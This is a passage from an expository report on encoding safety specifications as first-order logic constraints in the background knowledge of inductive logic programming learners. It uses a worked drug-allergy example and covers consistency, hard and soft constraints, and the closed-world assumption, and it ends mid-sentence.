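# Writing safety specifications in first-order logic as background knowledge for symbolic learners

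## First-order logic, symbolic learners and background knowledge

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns general rules from examples and from logical statements, called background knowledge, that a person supplies beforehand. A person who wants a safe system could therefore add a statement of what is safe to the background knowledge. This raises the separate questions of whether anyone can write such a statement and whether the learned rules will satisfy it.

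In *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020) compared ILP with neural networks and found that background knowledge is a natural place for safety specifications. They also listed reasons for doubt, including that human values are hard to express in logic.

### Predicates, rules and entailment

First-order logic describes objects, their properties and their relations. A predicate is a symbol for a property or relation, and applying it to particular things or variables forms an atom. The atom ill(ann) means that Ann is ill, and older(ann, bob) means that Ann is older than Bob. Lower-case names stand for particular things, and capital letters such as X are variables. The quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists") turn atoms with variables into general claims. For example, ∀X (ill(X) → give(X)) means that for all X, if X is ill, X gets the drug,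 and ∃X allergic(X) means that at least one person is allergic. Propositional logic, a simpler system without variables, would need a separate statement for each patient.

Logic programmers put a rule's conclusion first and leave out the "for all", so the first of those claims becomes give(X) ← ill(X). The part before the arrow is the head, the part after it is the body, and a comma in the body means "and". A rule with exactly one conclusion is a definite clause, and a fact such as ill(ann) is a definite clause with an empty body. A clause with a body but no head is a constraint, which means that the conditions in its body may not all be true together. Prohibitions are usually written as constraints.

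Most ILP systems work with definite clauses or something close to them, because reasoning with arbitrary clauses takes too much computation (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020, *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*). This restriction limits what they can express. For example, no definite clause can state that either Ann or Bob carries an infection without specifying which one.

A set of statements A entails a statement C when C is true in every situation in which A is true. For example, ill(ann) and give(X) ← ill(X) together entail give(ann), because substituting ann for X makes the body of the rule match the known fact. A set of statements is consistent when no contradiction follows from it. Definite clauses on their own are always consistent, because a situation in which every atom is true satisfies them all. Adding a constraint or a negated statement can make the set inconsistent.

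None of this depends on what the names mean. If someone replaces ill with q7 throughout the input, a symbolic learner returns the same rule with q7 in it, and Leech and colleagues count this as a form of robustness. Likewise, allergic(X) refers to allergies only because the people who enter the facts use it that way. Language models, however, may rely on a name's ordinary associations. *ALBI* (2026), a system in which a language model proposes rules and the logic programming language Prolog checks them, therefore includes a second version of each of its 30 benchmark tasks with anonymized names.

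### What counts as false

A patient's file does not list every condition the patient lacks. Logic programs deal with this through the closed-world assumption, the convention that whatever the program cannot derive is false. Negation as failure brings the same idea inside a rule: "not p" holds when p cannot be derived. One can then write

give(X) ← ill(X), not allergic(X)

With no allergy on file for Ann, "not allergic(ann)" holds, so give(ann) follows and she gets the drug. If a nurse later enters allergic(ann), give(ann) no longer follows. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because new information can remove old conclusions. This never happens with definite clauses alone.

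This kind of negation suits rules with exceptions, which are common in law. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) encodes articles of the Italian Criminal Code in answer set programming, a logic programming language built around such negation. If a thief wrenches an object away, the encoding classifies the crime as snatch theft unless the program can derive violence against the person, in which case the charge becomes robbery.

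This convenience is dangerous in medicine because the program treats a patient who was never tested for an allergy the same as one who tested negative. Ordinary logical negation, ¬allergic(ann), is stronger because it must follow from something in the record.

### The learning task

An ILP task has three inputs: the background knowledge B, a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻. The output is a hypothesis H, a set of rules. Here is a very small task about whom to give a drug:

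```
B:   ill(ann).   ill(bob).   ill(bea).   allergic(bea).
E+:  give(ann).  give(bob).
E-:  give(carl).
```

Carl is healthy. B contains no fact ill(carl), so under the closed-world assumption he is not ill. The learner has to find an H that meets two conditions, where ⊨ stands for "entails":

- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every positive example e
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every negative example e

Cropper and Dumančić call a hypothesis complete if it meets the first condition and consistent if it meets the second. This special sense of "consistent" is related to the general one. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, treat a negative example as a denial, here ¬give(carl), and require that B, H and the denials together yield no contradiction. With definite clauses, a contradiction arises exactly when B and H entail give(carl). Muggleton and De Raedt also require that B alone not entail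 the positive examples, since there would then be nothing to learn.

The rule give(X) ← ill(X) passes. Ann and Bob are ill, so give(ann) and give(bob) follow. The program cannot derive give(carl) because it cannot derive ill(carl). Three predicates and four people make twelve possible atoms, and seven of them follow from B and this rule: the four facts in B, plus give(ann), give(bob) and give(bea).

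The last of these is the trouble. Bea is allergic, and she gets the drug. The examples contain nothing about her, and other rules would have treated her differently:

| Candidate rule | Ann and Bob get the drug | Carl gets the drug | Bea gets the drug | Fits the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give(X), with no conditions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| give(X) ← allergic(X) | no | no | yes | no |
| give(X) ← ill(X), allergic(X) | no | no | yes | no |
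| give(X) ← ill(X) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| give(X) ← ill(X), not allergic(X) | yes | no | no | yes |

Two rules fit the data equally well. Many systems favor shorter hypotheses, and here the shorter one is the rule that harms Bea. B contained the fact allergic(bea), but nothing that connected allergy with the drug.

The outcome depends on leaving Bea unlabelled. Muggleton and De Raedt report that most applications of their day listed only positive examples and obtained the negative ones through the closed-world assumption. Here, that assumption would make give(bea) a negative example, so give(X) ← ill(X) would fail. But it is a poor general remedy, because it would also treat every patient nobody has yet considered as one who must not get the drug.

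Before a learner searches for such a rule, the user restricts which rules the learner may consider, for instance by naming the predicates that can appear in a body. This restriction is called the language bias. Santi, Dal Palù and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* that one head predicate and h permitted body predicates give 2^h possible rules. The two predicates ill and allergic give the first four rows of the table. Twenty predicates would give more than a million rules, so a good search avoids testing most of them.

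Popper, an ILP system that several 2026 papers use, runs a loop that *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) describes as generate, test and constrain. It proposes a hypothesis, tests it on the examples, and uses each failure to narrow the search. Suppose it begins with give(X) ← allergic(X). This rule wrongly excludes Ann and Bob. Adding a condition to the body can only exclude more people, so Popper can discard give(X) ← ill(X), allergic(X) without testing it.

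Real examples contain errors, and often no hypothesis meets both conditions. Most systems then search for one that entails as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. FastLAS2, the system that Santi and colleagues use, attaches a penalty to each example and searches for the hypothesis with the lowest sum of the penalties for missed examples and a user-defined score for its rules.

### Origins and present uses

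Research on learning in logic began before Stephen Muggleton founded ILP as a field in 1991. Gordon Plotkin studied in the early 1970s when one clause is more general than another, and Ehud Shapiro built a system in the early 1980s that induced Prolog programs from examples. According to Muggleton and De Raedt, ILP was attractive because the decision-tree learners then in use were limited to essentially propositional logic and had difficulty using substantial background knowledge.

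ILP had an early success in drug design. In 1992 Ross King and colleagues gave an ILP system pairs of drugs, with the more active drug in each pair marked, and background knowledge about their chemical structure. The system returned readable rules for when one drug is more active than another. King's group later built the Robot Scientist, which used ILP to form hypotheses about yeast genetics and then ran the experiments to test them.

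The field has stayed small. Leech and colleagues counted about 130 listed ILP researchers worldwide in 2020, compared with about 420 people at one deep learning laboratory. Much of the work from 2026 uses ILP to explain or check what another system does. Santi and colleagues learn rules that explain which symbols human forecasters choose for an Italian region's weather map after looking at the output of several neural networks. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses the recorded states and actions of agents that learned by trial and reward to induce rules that describe their decisions. *Reason Popper-ly* learns a table of how relations combine (for example, "mother" and "brother" combine into "uncle") and uses it to check a language model's reasoning steps.

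Some of these projects also add learned rules to B. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), Popper learns one part of a building task at a time, and each finished rule joins the background knowledge for the next part. Dovier and colleagues also add rules learned from past verdicts, but they mark each one so that users can see whether a result rests on the legal code or on earlier judgments, which do not bind Italian courts. Marking learned rules would also make sense for safety requirements, because a rule that someone laid down and a rule that a program inferred from cases deserve different degrees of trust.

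### Purpose, written specification and behaviour

A specification is a statement of what a system is supposed to do or never do. AI safety researchers often use a division that Ortega and Maini proposed in 2018 between specification, which concerns the system's purpose; robustness, which concerns how it withstands disturbances; and assurance, which concerns monitoring and control. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, took its three headings from this division. Under specification, Ortega and Maini distinguished the ideal specification, which the designers have in mind; the design specification, which they actually build into the system; and the revealed specification, which best describes how the system behaves.

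Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use a robot that carries a mug to distinguish what designers want, what they write and what the system does. The designers want the mug moved in reasonable time with nothing broken. They might write a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The robot's behaviour may match neither the designers' intent nor the formula. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates specification from validation, which checks the written specification against people's needs.

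In the medication task, the ideal is roughly that sick people get the drug and it harms nobody. The design specification consists of B, the three labelled examples and the language bias. The behaviour includes giving Bea a dose.

It is not obvious which step went wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which follows Ortega and Maini's scheme, places one kind of failure between ideal and design, where the designers give incorrect feedback, and another between design and behaviour, where the feedback is correct but fits several goals and the system ends up with an unintended one. Every label in the medication task is correct, which suggests the second kind. But the designers cared about allergies and wrote no requirement about them, which fits the account of misspecification in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) as a gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented.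 The diagnosis matters less here than it might elsewhere, because on either reading the designers can fix the problem by writing more down.

The designers could add give(bea) to the negative examples. That would rule out the harmful rule, but the new label covers only one patient, and whether the next allergic patient gets the drug would still depend on the rule the learner found instead. If the designers have the time and knowledge, they could instead write a general statement in B that nobody allergic gets the drug. It would apply to every patient whose allergy is on record, including those not mentioned in any example.

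## How to state a system's purpose as a logical constraint

To add a general statement about allergies to B, the designers choose predicates, write the purpose as a sentence of first-order logic and turn the sentence into clauses. Once the clauses are in B, the learner rejects any hypothesis that contradicts them. Software can convert the sentence and reject hypotheses, but people have to choose the predicates and write the sentence.

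### From a sentence to a clause

The medication task already has the predicates it needs, allergic and give. If the ward stocked several drugs, they would be too coarse, since a patient with a penicillin allergy can still take aspirin. The designers would then need give(X, D) and allergic(X, D), where D is a drug, and somebody would have to enter the drug along with each allergy.

The part of the purpose that went wrong with Bea is that nobody allergic gets the drug:

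∀X ¬(give(X) ∧ allergic(X))

Here ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A clause joins atoms and negated atoms with "or" (∨), so the next step moves the negation inwards. Logic programmers again leave out the "for all":

¬give(X) ∨ ¬allergic(X)

When they write a clause with an arrow, plain atoms go in the head and negated atoms go in the body. This clause has no plain atoms, so its head is empty:

← give(X), allergic(X)

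Some sentences need more than one clause. "Nobody who is allergic or pregnant gets the drug" becomes one constraint about allergy and another about pregnancy. A requirement that some doctor has approved every dose contains a "there exists", which a constraint cannot express directly. Negation as failure and a helper predicate get around this:

```
approved(X) ← approves(Y, X)
← give(X), not approved(X)
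```

A prohibition is only part of a purpose, because a rule that gives the drug to nobody satisfies the allergy constraint. The designers could leave the rest to the positive examples, or they could write it down too:

← ill(X), not allergic(X), not give(X)

This constraint forbids leaving an ill patient untreated unless they have a recorded allergy. Together with the allergy constraint, it determines which ill patients get the drug, so the learner only has to learn about healthy patients such as Carl. Leech and colleagues warn that heavily customising a learner's bias comes close to coding the solution by hand. Adding many constraints can have the same effect.

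Putting the rule give(X) ← ill(X) into B next to the allergy constraint would be a mistake. B would then entail both that Bea gets the drug and that she doesn't, before the learner had proposed anything. In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, so any hypothesis would "entail" the positive examples. Muggleton and De Raedt exclude one case of this by requiring that B not contradict the negative examples before learning starts. A designer who adds constraints should also check that B does not contradict itself.

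### The medication task with the constraint

With the allergy constraint added, the task looks like this:

```
B:   ill(ann).   ill(bob).   ill(bea).   allergic(bea).
     ← give(X), allergic(X).
E+:  give(ann).  give(bob).
E-:  give(carl).
```

Suppose the learner proposes give(X) ← ill(X), the short rule that fitted the examples before. The rule still yields give(bea), and B contains allergic(bea), so both conditions of the constraint are true when X is bea. The constraint forbids this, so the learner finds a contradiction and rejects the rule, even though no example mentions Bea.

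Now suppose the learner proposes give(X) ← ill(X), not allergic(X), the other rule that fitted the examples. Bea's recorded allergy keeps the program from deriving give(bea), so the constraint's conditions are never true together. This rule is the only one left of the five considered earlier.

A contradiction can also let the learner discard hypotheses without testing them. Muggleton and De Raedt point out that when a hypothesis contradicts B and a negative example, so does every more general hypothesis. The same reasoning applies to a constraint. For example, dropping the condition ill(X) from the rejected rule gives Bea the drug too. This works for definite clauses, where adding a rule or dropping a condition never removes a conclusion.

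The surviving rule contains a "not", which some learners cannot produce. Cropper and Dumančić give the example of birds that fly and a penguin that does not. A general rule is difficult to find here without negation as failure, which lets the learner return "birds fly unless they are penguins". In their comparison of systems, Popper learns only definite clauses but accepts negation in the background knowledge. A Popper user could therefore define tolerates(X) ← not allergic(X) in B and let the system learn give(X) ← ill(X), tolerates(X). Without that definition, a learner that is allowed to use people's names in its output could return the two facts give(ann) and give(bob), which fit the examples and satisfy the constraint but would not give the drug to any future patient.

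### Weak and strong consistency

Leech and colleagues propose this procedure in general form: to guarantee that a learned program satisfies a specification, encode the specification in first-order logic and add it to B. They distinguish two degrees of consistency. With negative examples written as denials, the usual definitions are:

- H is weakly consistent if B ∪ H ⊭ false, so that the hypothesis does not contradict the background knowledge.
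- H is strongly consistent if B ∪ H ∪ E⁻ ⊭ false, so that it does not contradict the background knowledge and the negative examples taken together.

The version of the paper on Leech's website defines strong consistency with the positive examples, E⁺. This report uses the negative examples instead, as do Muggleton and De Raedt and the lecture slides *Formal Setting for ILP*. If B and H already entail every positive example, adding those examples cannot create a new contradiction, so the version with E⁺ requires no more than weak consistency and would allow a rule that gives the drug to Carl.

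The two versions also differ when a label is wrong. Suppose someone mistakenly lists give(bea) as a positive example. That label contradicts B under the allergy constraint, so no hypothesis can be strongly consistent in the E⁺ sense. The rule that excludes allergic patients is still strongly consistent in the E⁻ sense, and a learner that tolerates errors can return it despite the bad label.

Weak consistency is the condition that matters for a safety specification. Without the constraint, every hypothesis made of definite clauses would be weakly consistent, and the learner would have no grounds to reject give(X) ← ill(X). *Formal Setting for ILP* allows a system with noisy data to disregard both weak and strong consistency. Giving up strong consistency is reasonable when some labels are wrong, but a learner that also gave up weak consistency could return the rule that harms Bea.

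### Caveats to the proposal

One of the caveats Leech and colleagues give is a reason to put a specification in B instead of conveying it through examples. A learner that tolerates errors can choose a rule that contradicts an example. Suppose give(bea) is now a negative example, and the learner prefers the rule with the lowest score, adding one point for each atom in the rule and one for each example it gets wrong. The rule give(X) ← ill(X) has two atoms and gets Bea wrong, and the rule that adds "not allergic(X)" has three atoms and no errors, so both score three. If an error added only half a point, the learner would choose the first rule, which is harmful.

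This applies to general statements as well as single cases. Muggleton and De Raedt let users supply clauses as evidence, such as ← grandfather(X, X), which means nobody is their own grandfather. They describe such clauses as a partial specification that narrows the acceptable hypotheses. But a learner that accepts some errors to get a shorter hypothesis might violate a clause supplied as evidence, so a prohibition is better placed in the background knowledge, B.

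Probabilistic ILP systems attach probabilities to rules and search for a program that makes the positive examples likely and the negative ones unlikely. Leech and colleagues note that the resulting program can violate even weak consistency. For example, it might give Bea the drug with a small probability even though the designers specified that she should never receive it.

An incomplete search algorithm may miss a solution that exists, so a designer who adds a constraint and gets no answer cannot tell whether the constraint conflicts with the examples or the search overlooked a rule. Some systems avoid this problem, including ILASP, a family of algorithms for learning answer set programs. Law (2018) introduced ILASP and proved it sound and complete, which means that every answer it returns is a solution and that it finds a solution whenever one exists.

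Some concepts are hard to express in first-order logic. In computer vision, for example, learned concepts outperformed hand-coded ones. Leech and colleagues also doubt that anyone will completely encode human values, because people's values conflict and depend on context, although deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, captures part of them.

### Constraints in existing systems

ILP users have written constraints for a long time, mostly to help the learner find good rules. Cropper and Dumančić give the example of learning when one company can lend to another. A user who knows that companies with the same parent may not lend to each other can add that beforehand. One way to write it is:

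← lend(A, B), parent(C, A), parent(C, B)

This constraint covers every pair of companies whose ownership is on record. In other work that Cropper and Dumančić describe, Inoue and colleagues used constraints to mark impossible connections in a network of causes. Evans and colleagues used constraints when inducing theories of sensory sequences, and argued that they were necessary for accurate predictions. None of these uses was about safety, but safety constraints rely on the same mechanism.

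In answer set programming, an answer set is a set of atoms that the program accepts as one complete, coherent description of a situation. A program can have one, several or none. A hard constraint removes every answer set in which its conditions hold. Suppose a program leaves open whether each ill patient gets the drug. If Ann, Bob and Bea are ill, the program has eight answer sets, and the allergy constraint removes the four in which Bea gets the drug. If the program instead contains give(X) ← ill(X), Bea gets the drug in the only candidate answer set. The constraint removes that set, so the contradiction between the rule and the constraint leaves the program with no answer set.

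Because a program can have several answer sets, a learner also needs a convention for when the program fits the examples. Brave learners accept a program if at least one answer set covers the examples, while cautious learners require all of them to. Law found brave learning too weak for some tasks and cautious learning too strong for others, and ILASP combines them. A brave learner might accept the program with eight answer sets, because in one of them Ann and Bob get the drug and Bea does not. The hard constraint in B protects Bea under either convention because it eliminates every answer set that violates it.

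ILASP can also learn constraints. Cropper and Dumančić show a program it can learn for Hamiltonian graphs, which have a closed route that visits every node once. The program lets each edge belong to the route or not, and two learned constraints rule out routes that miss a node or enter a node from two different nodes. A constraint in an ILASP program may therefore be a requirement set by a person or a rule the system inferred.

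In Popper, "constraint" has another meaning, a restriction that the system places on its own search after a hypothesis fails. Such a constraint restricts rules but not what may happen to a patient. Cropper and Dumančić make a similar distinction among the restrictions a user sets. A syntactic bias limits the form of the rules, while a semantic bias limits how the learned program behaves. The allergy constraint is semantic. A syntactic version might require every rule for give to contain the condition "not allergic(X)". That would cover allergic patients who arrive after learning, regardless of who was in the record during learning. It would also exclude give(X) ← ill(X), cleared(X), which is just as safe if doctors clear only patients without allergies.

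### Hard and soft constraints

The constraints discussed so far are hard, meaning that a hypothesis either satisfies them or does not. A soft constraint expresses a preference that other considerations can outweigh. In answer set programming, soft constraints are called weak constraints, and they rank a program's answer sets from better to worse. Law extended ILASP to learn them from examples of which answer set someone prefers. "Avoid giving the drug to frail patients where possible" would be a natural weak constraint, while "never give it to allergic patients" should be a hard one.

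Designers usually give neural networks soft constraints. Training adjusts a network's numerical parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors, and designers add a penalty to the loss for breaking the requirement. Leech and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most deep learning methods worked this way because hard constraints were computationally impractical for networks with millions of parameters.

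A small calculation shows how a penalty differs from a hard constraint. Suppose a network receives no information about allergies, and therefore assigns the same probability p of getting the drug to Ann, Bob and Bea. Ann and Bob should get it, and a standard loss for these two examples is −2 ln p, which falls as p rises. For Bea the designers add a penalty λp, where λ sets how much a violation matters:

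loss = −2 ln p + λp

If λ is 2 or less, the loss is lowest at p = 1, and the penalty changes nothing. For larger λ, the loss is lowest at p = 2/λ. With λ = 4, Bea gets the drug with probability one half, and so do Ann and Bob. With λ = 20, the probability is one tenth, and no finite λ brings it to zero.

If the network did receive the allergy records, training could push Bea's probability towards zero and leave Ann's and Bob's high. But when the requirement and the data conflict, the network returns a compromise without any sign in its output that it is one. A symbolic learner with a hard constraint and no access to the predicate allergic in its rules would find no general rule that fits, so the designers would learn that something was missing.

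Designers can also leave training unchanged and add a symbolic check on the network's output, much as *ALBI* and *Reason Popper-ly* do for language models. On the medication task, a filter could block any dose for a patient with a recorded allergy, whatever the network recommended. This imposes a hard constraint on the output without constraining millions of parameters. But someone would still have to write the same sentence with the same predicates, so the difficulties of writing specifications are not limited to ILP.

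### The case for written constraints

ILP learns rules in the same language as the specification, so a pharmacist who can read ← give(X), allergic(X) can also read give(X) ← ill(X), not allergic(X) and see how they relate. Leech and colleagues cite a small study of 16 participants in which access to an ILP program let people apply a concept they had not been able to work out themselves, though the benefit shrank as the programs became more complex. The search steps are also symbolic, so a user can in principle trace a rule back to particular inputs, though this is hardly practical over thousands of steps.

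A shared language also makes checking easier. Deciding whether a system satisfies a specification is NP-hard for both logic programs and neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Leech and colleagues argue that checking is often easy in practice for ILP when the specification is in Datalog, a restricted logic programming language without complex terms such as lists. The checker adds the negation of the specification to the program and looks for a contradiction.

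To check that the rule give(X) ← ill(X) meets the requirement that every ill child gets the drug, we negate the requirement and assume that some ill child c does not get the drug. The rule implies give(c), which contradicts the assumption, so the rule meets the requirement for every child, including those in no record. A prohibition needs a different check, because definite clauses alone never entail that someone does not get the drug. Leech and colleagues reported in 2020 that methods for checking neural networks could handle thousands of nodes if they always gave a definite answer, and about 100,000 if they sometimes gave none.

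People can also edit a learned program without running the learner again. If the hospital finds out that the drug is dangerous in pregnancy, someone can add "not pregnant(X)" to the rule. Leech and colleagues observe that adding the specification itself as a clause is the smallest possible edit, if the program stays consistent. If the rule were left unchanged, adding a constraint about pregnancy would produce a contradiction as soon as a nurse entered an ill patient who was pregnant and had no allergy. The designers of a neural network would normally have to train it further and would have little control over what else changed.

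Some researchers had earlier gone further, arguing from advantages like these that designers should build safe learning agents with ILP and other logic-based methods instead of reinforcement learning, in which behaviour emerges from trial and reward. They defined safe learning agents as agents whose learned behaviour people can predict and analyse. This definition counts some unsafe logic programs as safe. For example, anyone can predict what give(X) ← ill(X) will do, but it will still give Bea the drug. Leech and colleagues require a safe system to have correct specification and robustness as well as assurance.

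Leech and colleagues are also more cautious about how far ILP can replace other methods. By 2020, deep learning had taken over fields in which ILP once did well, such as chemistry and protein structure prediction. ILP's readable rules depend on data already in symbolic form, and the hybrids of logic and neural networks they surveyed tended to lose the properties that made ILP attractive. Leech and colleagues see a role for ILP in producing specifications that people check and then pass to other learning systems.

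## What a constraint in the background knowledge guarantees

Leech and colleagues propose guaranteeing that the learned program satisfies a specification s by adding s to the background knowledge B. This worked in the medication task because the learner checked for contradictions and because B contained both Bea and her allergy. If the check, Bea or her allergy is missing, a learner can accept a rule that harms an allergic patient even though the constraint is in B.

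### Whether the learner enforces the constraint

Suppose s is the requirement that every ill child gets the drug, written as the definite clause give(X) ← ill(X), child(X). Definite clauses never contradict each other, so adding s to B cannot rule out any hypothesis made of definite clauses. B and H together will satisfy s because B now contains s, but H alone may not, so a hospital that copied only the learned rules into its software would lose the requirement.

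A prohibition in the background knowledge rules out a hypothesis only if the learner checks whether the two contradict each other. The two basic conditions of an ILP task concern whether the background knowledge B and the hypothesis H together entail the examples. A learner that tests only those conditions never uses the constraint ← give(X), allergic(X), which says that give(X) and allergic(X) cannot both be true. Prolog does not enforce the constraint either, because it treats a clause without a head as a command to run once when the file loads.

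A consistency requirement in a system's formal definition does not show that the system enforces constraints. *FOLD-R++* (Wang and Gupta, 2021) describes a learner for rules with exceptions and requires B and H to be consistent. However, every clause it allows in B has a head, and it excludes definitions that depend on their own negation. If the heads are ordinary atoms, such a program is always consistent, so the requirement excludes nothing. The algorithm chooses a rule's conditions by counting the positive and negative examples that the rule covers.

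Designers who use a learner like this have to convey the allergy requirement through negative examples. Suppose they label give(bea) as negative. FOLD-R, the system's predecessor, would begin with give(X) ← ill(X), which still covers Bea. When no further condition helps, it swaps the positive and negative examples and learns what distinguishes the exceptions:

```
give(X) ← ill(X), not ab0(X)
ab0(X) ← allergic(X)
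```

The name ab0 stands for "abnormal". These two rules protect every patient with a recorded allergy, but only because allergy was the property that distinguished Bea. If she had also been the only patient over eighty, the learner could have made age the exception instead.

### Patients who arrive after learning

Now suppose that the learner does enforce constraints, but Bea has never been a patient:

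```
B:   ill(ann).   ill(bob).
     ← give(X), allergic(X).
E+:  give(ann).  give(bob).
E-:  give(carl).
```

The learner proposes give(X) ← ill(X). Ann and Bob get the drug under this rule, and neither has an allergy on record, so the learner finds no contradiction and accepts it. Adding "not allergic(X)" would also produce a rule that passes, but a longer one. The next day, a nurse enters ill(dan) and allergic(dan) for a new patient, Dan. The program derives give(dan), which violates the constraint.

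The constraint begins with an unwritten "for all", so it is easy to assume that the learner has tested the rule on every possible patient. It has tested the rule only on the record it was given. If F₀ is the set of facts on record during learning, the learner has established that

F₀ ∪ H ∪ {s} ⊭ false

A guarantee for future patients would require

F ∪ H ∪ {s} ⊭ false, for every set of facts F that the record might later contain.

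Muggleton and De Raedt point out that inductive conclusions are not guaranteed to follow from what the learner was given, and therefore need some other justification. A constraint in B narrows the choice of hypotheses, but generalizing from past patients to future ones is still induction.

Whether the record contains a patient like Bea is partly luck. If 1% of ill patients have the allergy, independently of one another, the probability that a record of 100 ill patients contains no allergic patient is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 patients it falls to about 5%. If the allergy affects one patient in 10,000, even a record of 1,000 ill patients will lack a case about 90% of the time. Rare dangers are a good reason to write a constraint instead of waiting for examples, but a constraint against a rare danger is also the most likely to have no effect on learning.

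Designers can compensate by inventing a patient and adding ill(test) and allergic(test) to B. The learner then has to reject give(X) ← ill(X). It needs no negative label, because the rule already contradicts the facts and the constraint. But if Ann and Bob are adults, the learner might return give(X) ← ill(X), adult(X). This rule passes because nobody entered adult(test), and it would still give the drug to an allergic adult.

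If the rules are definite clauses, the designers could give the test patient every property that a rule may mention. Adding facts never removes a conclusion, so any rule that could give the drug to some allergic patient would also give it to the test patient. However, even sensible rules would give the test patient the drug, because a definite rule can list reasons for a dose but cannot make an allergy count against one. The designers therefore need either negation or a property that allergic patients cannot have. For example, if doctors clear only patients without the allergy, the test patient can have every property except cleared, and the rule give(X) ← ill(X), cleared(X) passes.

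### Description and prescription

Suppose Bea is back on the ward and ill, but nobody has recorded her allergy. The learner again proposes give(X) ← ill(X). In classical logic, where a missing fact is merely unknown, B, H and s have the following consequences:

1. Bea is ill, so the rule entails give(bea).
2. The constraint entails that give(bea) and allergic(bea) are not both true.
3. Therefore Bea is not allergic.

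The program now contains a valid proof that Bea is not allergic, although she is. The designers meant s as a prescription to limit what the program does. In classical logic, however, s is a description of the ward, like the other statements in B, and it means that nobody allergic gets the drug here. If that were true and Bea got the drug, she could not be allergic.

Database designers have run into the same problem. *Bridging the Gap Between OWL and Relational Databases* (Motik, Horrocks and Sattler, 2009) gives the example of tax records in which every person must have a social security number. A relational database checks this requirement and rejects a person entered without a number. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for describing data in logic, treats the requirement as a true statement, so an OWL system accepts the person and infers that they have a number nobody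 has entered.

BioPAX, a shared vocabulary for exchanging data between biological databases, includes a statement intended to ensure that only three kinds of object have names. An OWL system infers from this statement that anything with a name belongs to one of the three kinds, so it cannot use the statement to find entries of the wrong type. Motik and colleagues propose keeping two sets of statements, one for the system to reason from and one for it to check the data against.

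The computer scientist Reiter argued in 1988 that integrity constraints concern the contents of a database, not the outside world. He considered two standard definitions of when a database satisfies a constraint and found a counterexample to each. The first requires only that the constraint be consistent with the database. A database whose only entry is that Mary is an employee would then satisfy "every employee has a social security number", because Mary might have a number that nobody entered. The second requires the database to entail the constraint. An empty database would then fail the same constraint, although it contains no employee without a number.

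Reiter's solution uses a symbol K, which he took from a logic by Hector Levesque. K p means that the database knows p. The requirement becomes

∀X (K emp(X) → ∃Y K ssn(X, Y))

In words, every known employee has a known number. The constraint is then a query, and the database satisfies it if the answer is yes. The empty database satisfies it, but Mary's does not. The system also no longer draws conclusions from the constraint, so the false proof about Bea disappears.

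The weak consistency check in ILP matches the definition that Mary's case defeats. Rewriting the allergy constraint with K shows that the designers could have meant either of two things:

- ∀X ¬K(give(X) ∧ allergic(X)): nobody known to be allergic gets the drug.
- ∀X (K give(X) → K ¬allergic(X)): only people known not to be allergic get the drug.

They differ for patients whom nobody has tested:

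| Allergy test on file | Forbid the drug to people known to be allergic | Require proof that the patient is not allergic |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | no dose | no dose |
| Negative | dose allowed | dose allowed |
| None | dose allowed | no dose |

The closed-world assumption removes the false proof in another way but does not protect Bea. Her file lists no allergy, so even the rule that checks for allergies, give(X) ← ill(X), not allergic(X), gives her the drug, and the program detects no violation of the constraint.

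To protect untested patients, the designers can make the dose depend on something that must be present in the record:

← give(X), not cleared(X)

Here cleared(X) means the file contains a negative allergy test. Missing information now prevents a dose instead of permitting one. But Ann and Bob have no test on file either, so the constraint conflicts with both positive examples until somebody tests them. Choosing between the two versions is a medical decision about whether a delayed dose or an allergic reaction is worse.

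Even a constraint about the record is a norm that people can break. Carmo, Demolombe and Jones divide the constraints used in information systems into necessary truths and deontic constraints, which concern what ought to be the case. Wieringa's *Actor-Oriented Specification of Dynamic and Deontic Integrity Constraints* gives the example of a library book due back within three weeks. If the borrower keeps it longer, the library should send a reminder. The late book violates the rule, but the library's records remain consistent. A constraint in the background knowledge B can represent such a violation only as a contradiction.

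### Proving a prohibition after learning

Since consistency during learning does not cover Dan, the designers could try to prove that the finished rules satisfy s for every patient. The earlier proof about ill children used resolution, which negates the requirement and looks for a contradiction.

This method fails for the allergy constraint, even with the rule give(X) ← ill(X), not allergic(X). Negating the constraint means assuming that some patient c is allergic and gets the drug. The rule states one sufficient condition for giving the drug but does not exclude others, so no contradiction follows. The proof therefore fails even though the rule is safe whenever the allergy is on record.

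Better software cannot solve this, because no sound method can derive a negative fact from a program of definite clauses, as Apt proves. When every atom is true, all the clauses hold but every negated atom is false, so no negated atom follows from the clauses. No prohibition follows either, since every prohibition is also false in that case. For example, the rule against giving the drug to allergic patients is broken because everybody is allergic and everybody gets the drug.

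The designers therefore need an extra assumption, that the rules for give list all the grounds on which anyone gets the drug. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, justified negation as failure in this way, by treating a database of clauses as shorthand for a set of complete definitions. Kowalski, writing about logic programs that represent legislation, observes that programmers then need to write only the "if" half of each definition. Clark's completion adds the "only if" half. For the careful rule, the completed definition is

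give(X) ↔ ill(X) ∧ ¬allergic(X)

where ↔ means "if and only if". Now the proof works:

1. Assume that c is allergic and gets the drug.
2. By the completed definition, anyone who gets the drug is not allergic, so c is not allergic.
3. This contradicts the assumption.

The proof doesn't depend on who c is, so it covers every patient the hospital will ever admit, including Dan. For the short rule, the completed definition is give(X) ↔ ill(X), so the same assumption yields only that c is ill, which is not a contradiction. Any patient who is both ill and allergic, such as Dan, is a counterexample.

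The designers have to be careful about which definitions they complete. Clark's completion normally covers every predicate, and as the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains, an atom with no clauses then counts as false. In the record without Bea, nobody has an allergy, so the completed definition of allergic is
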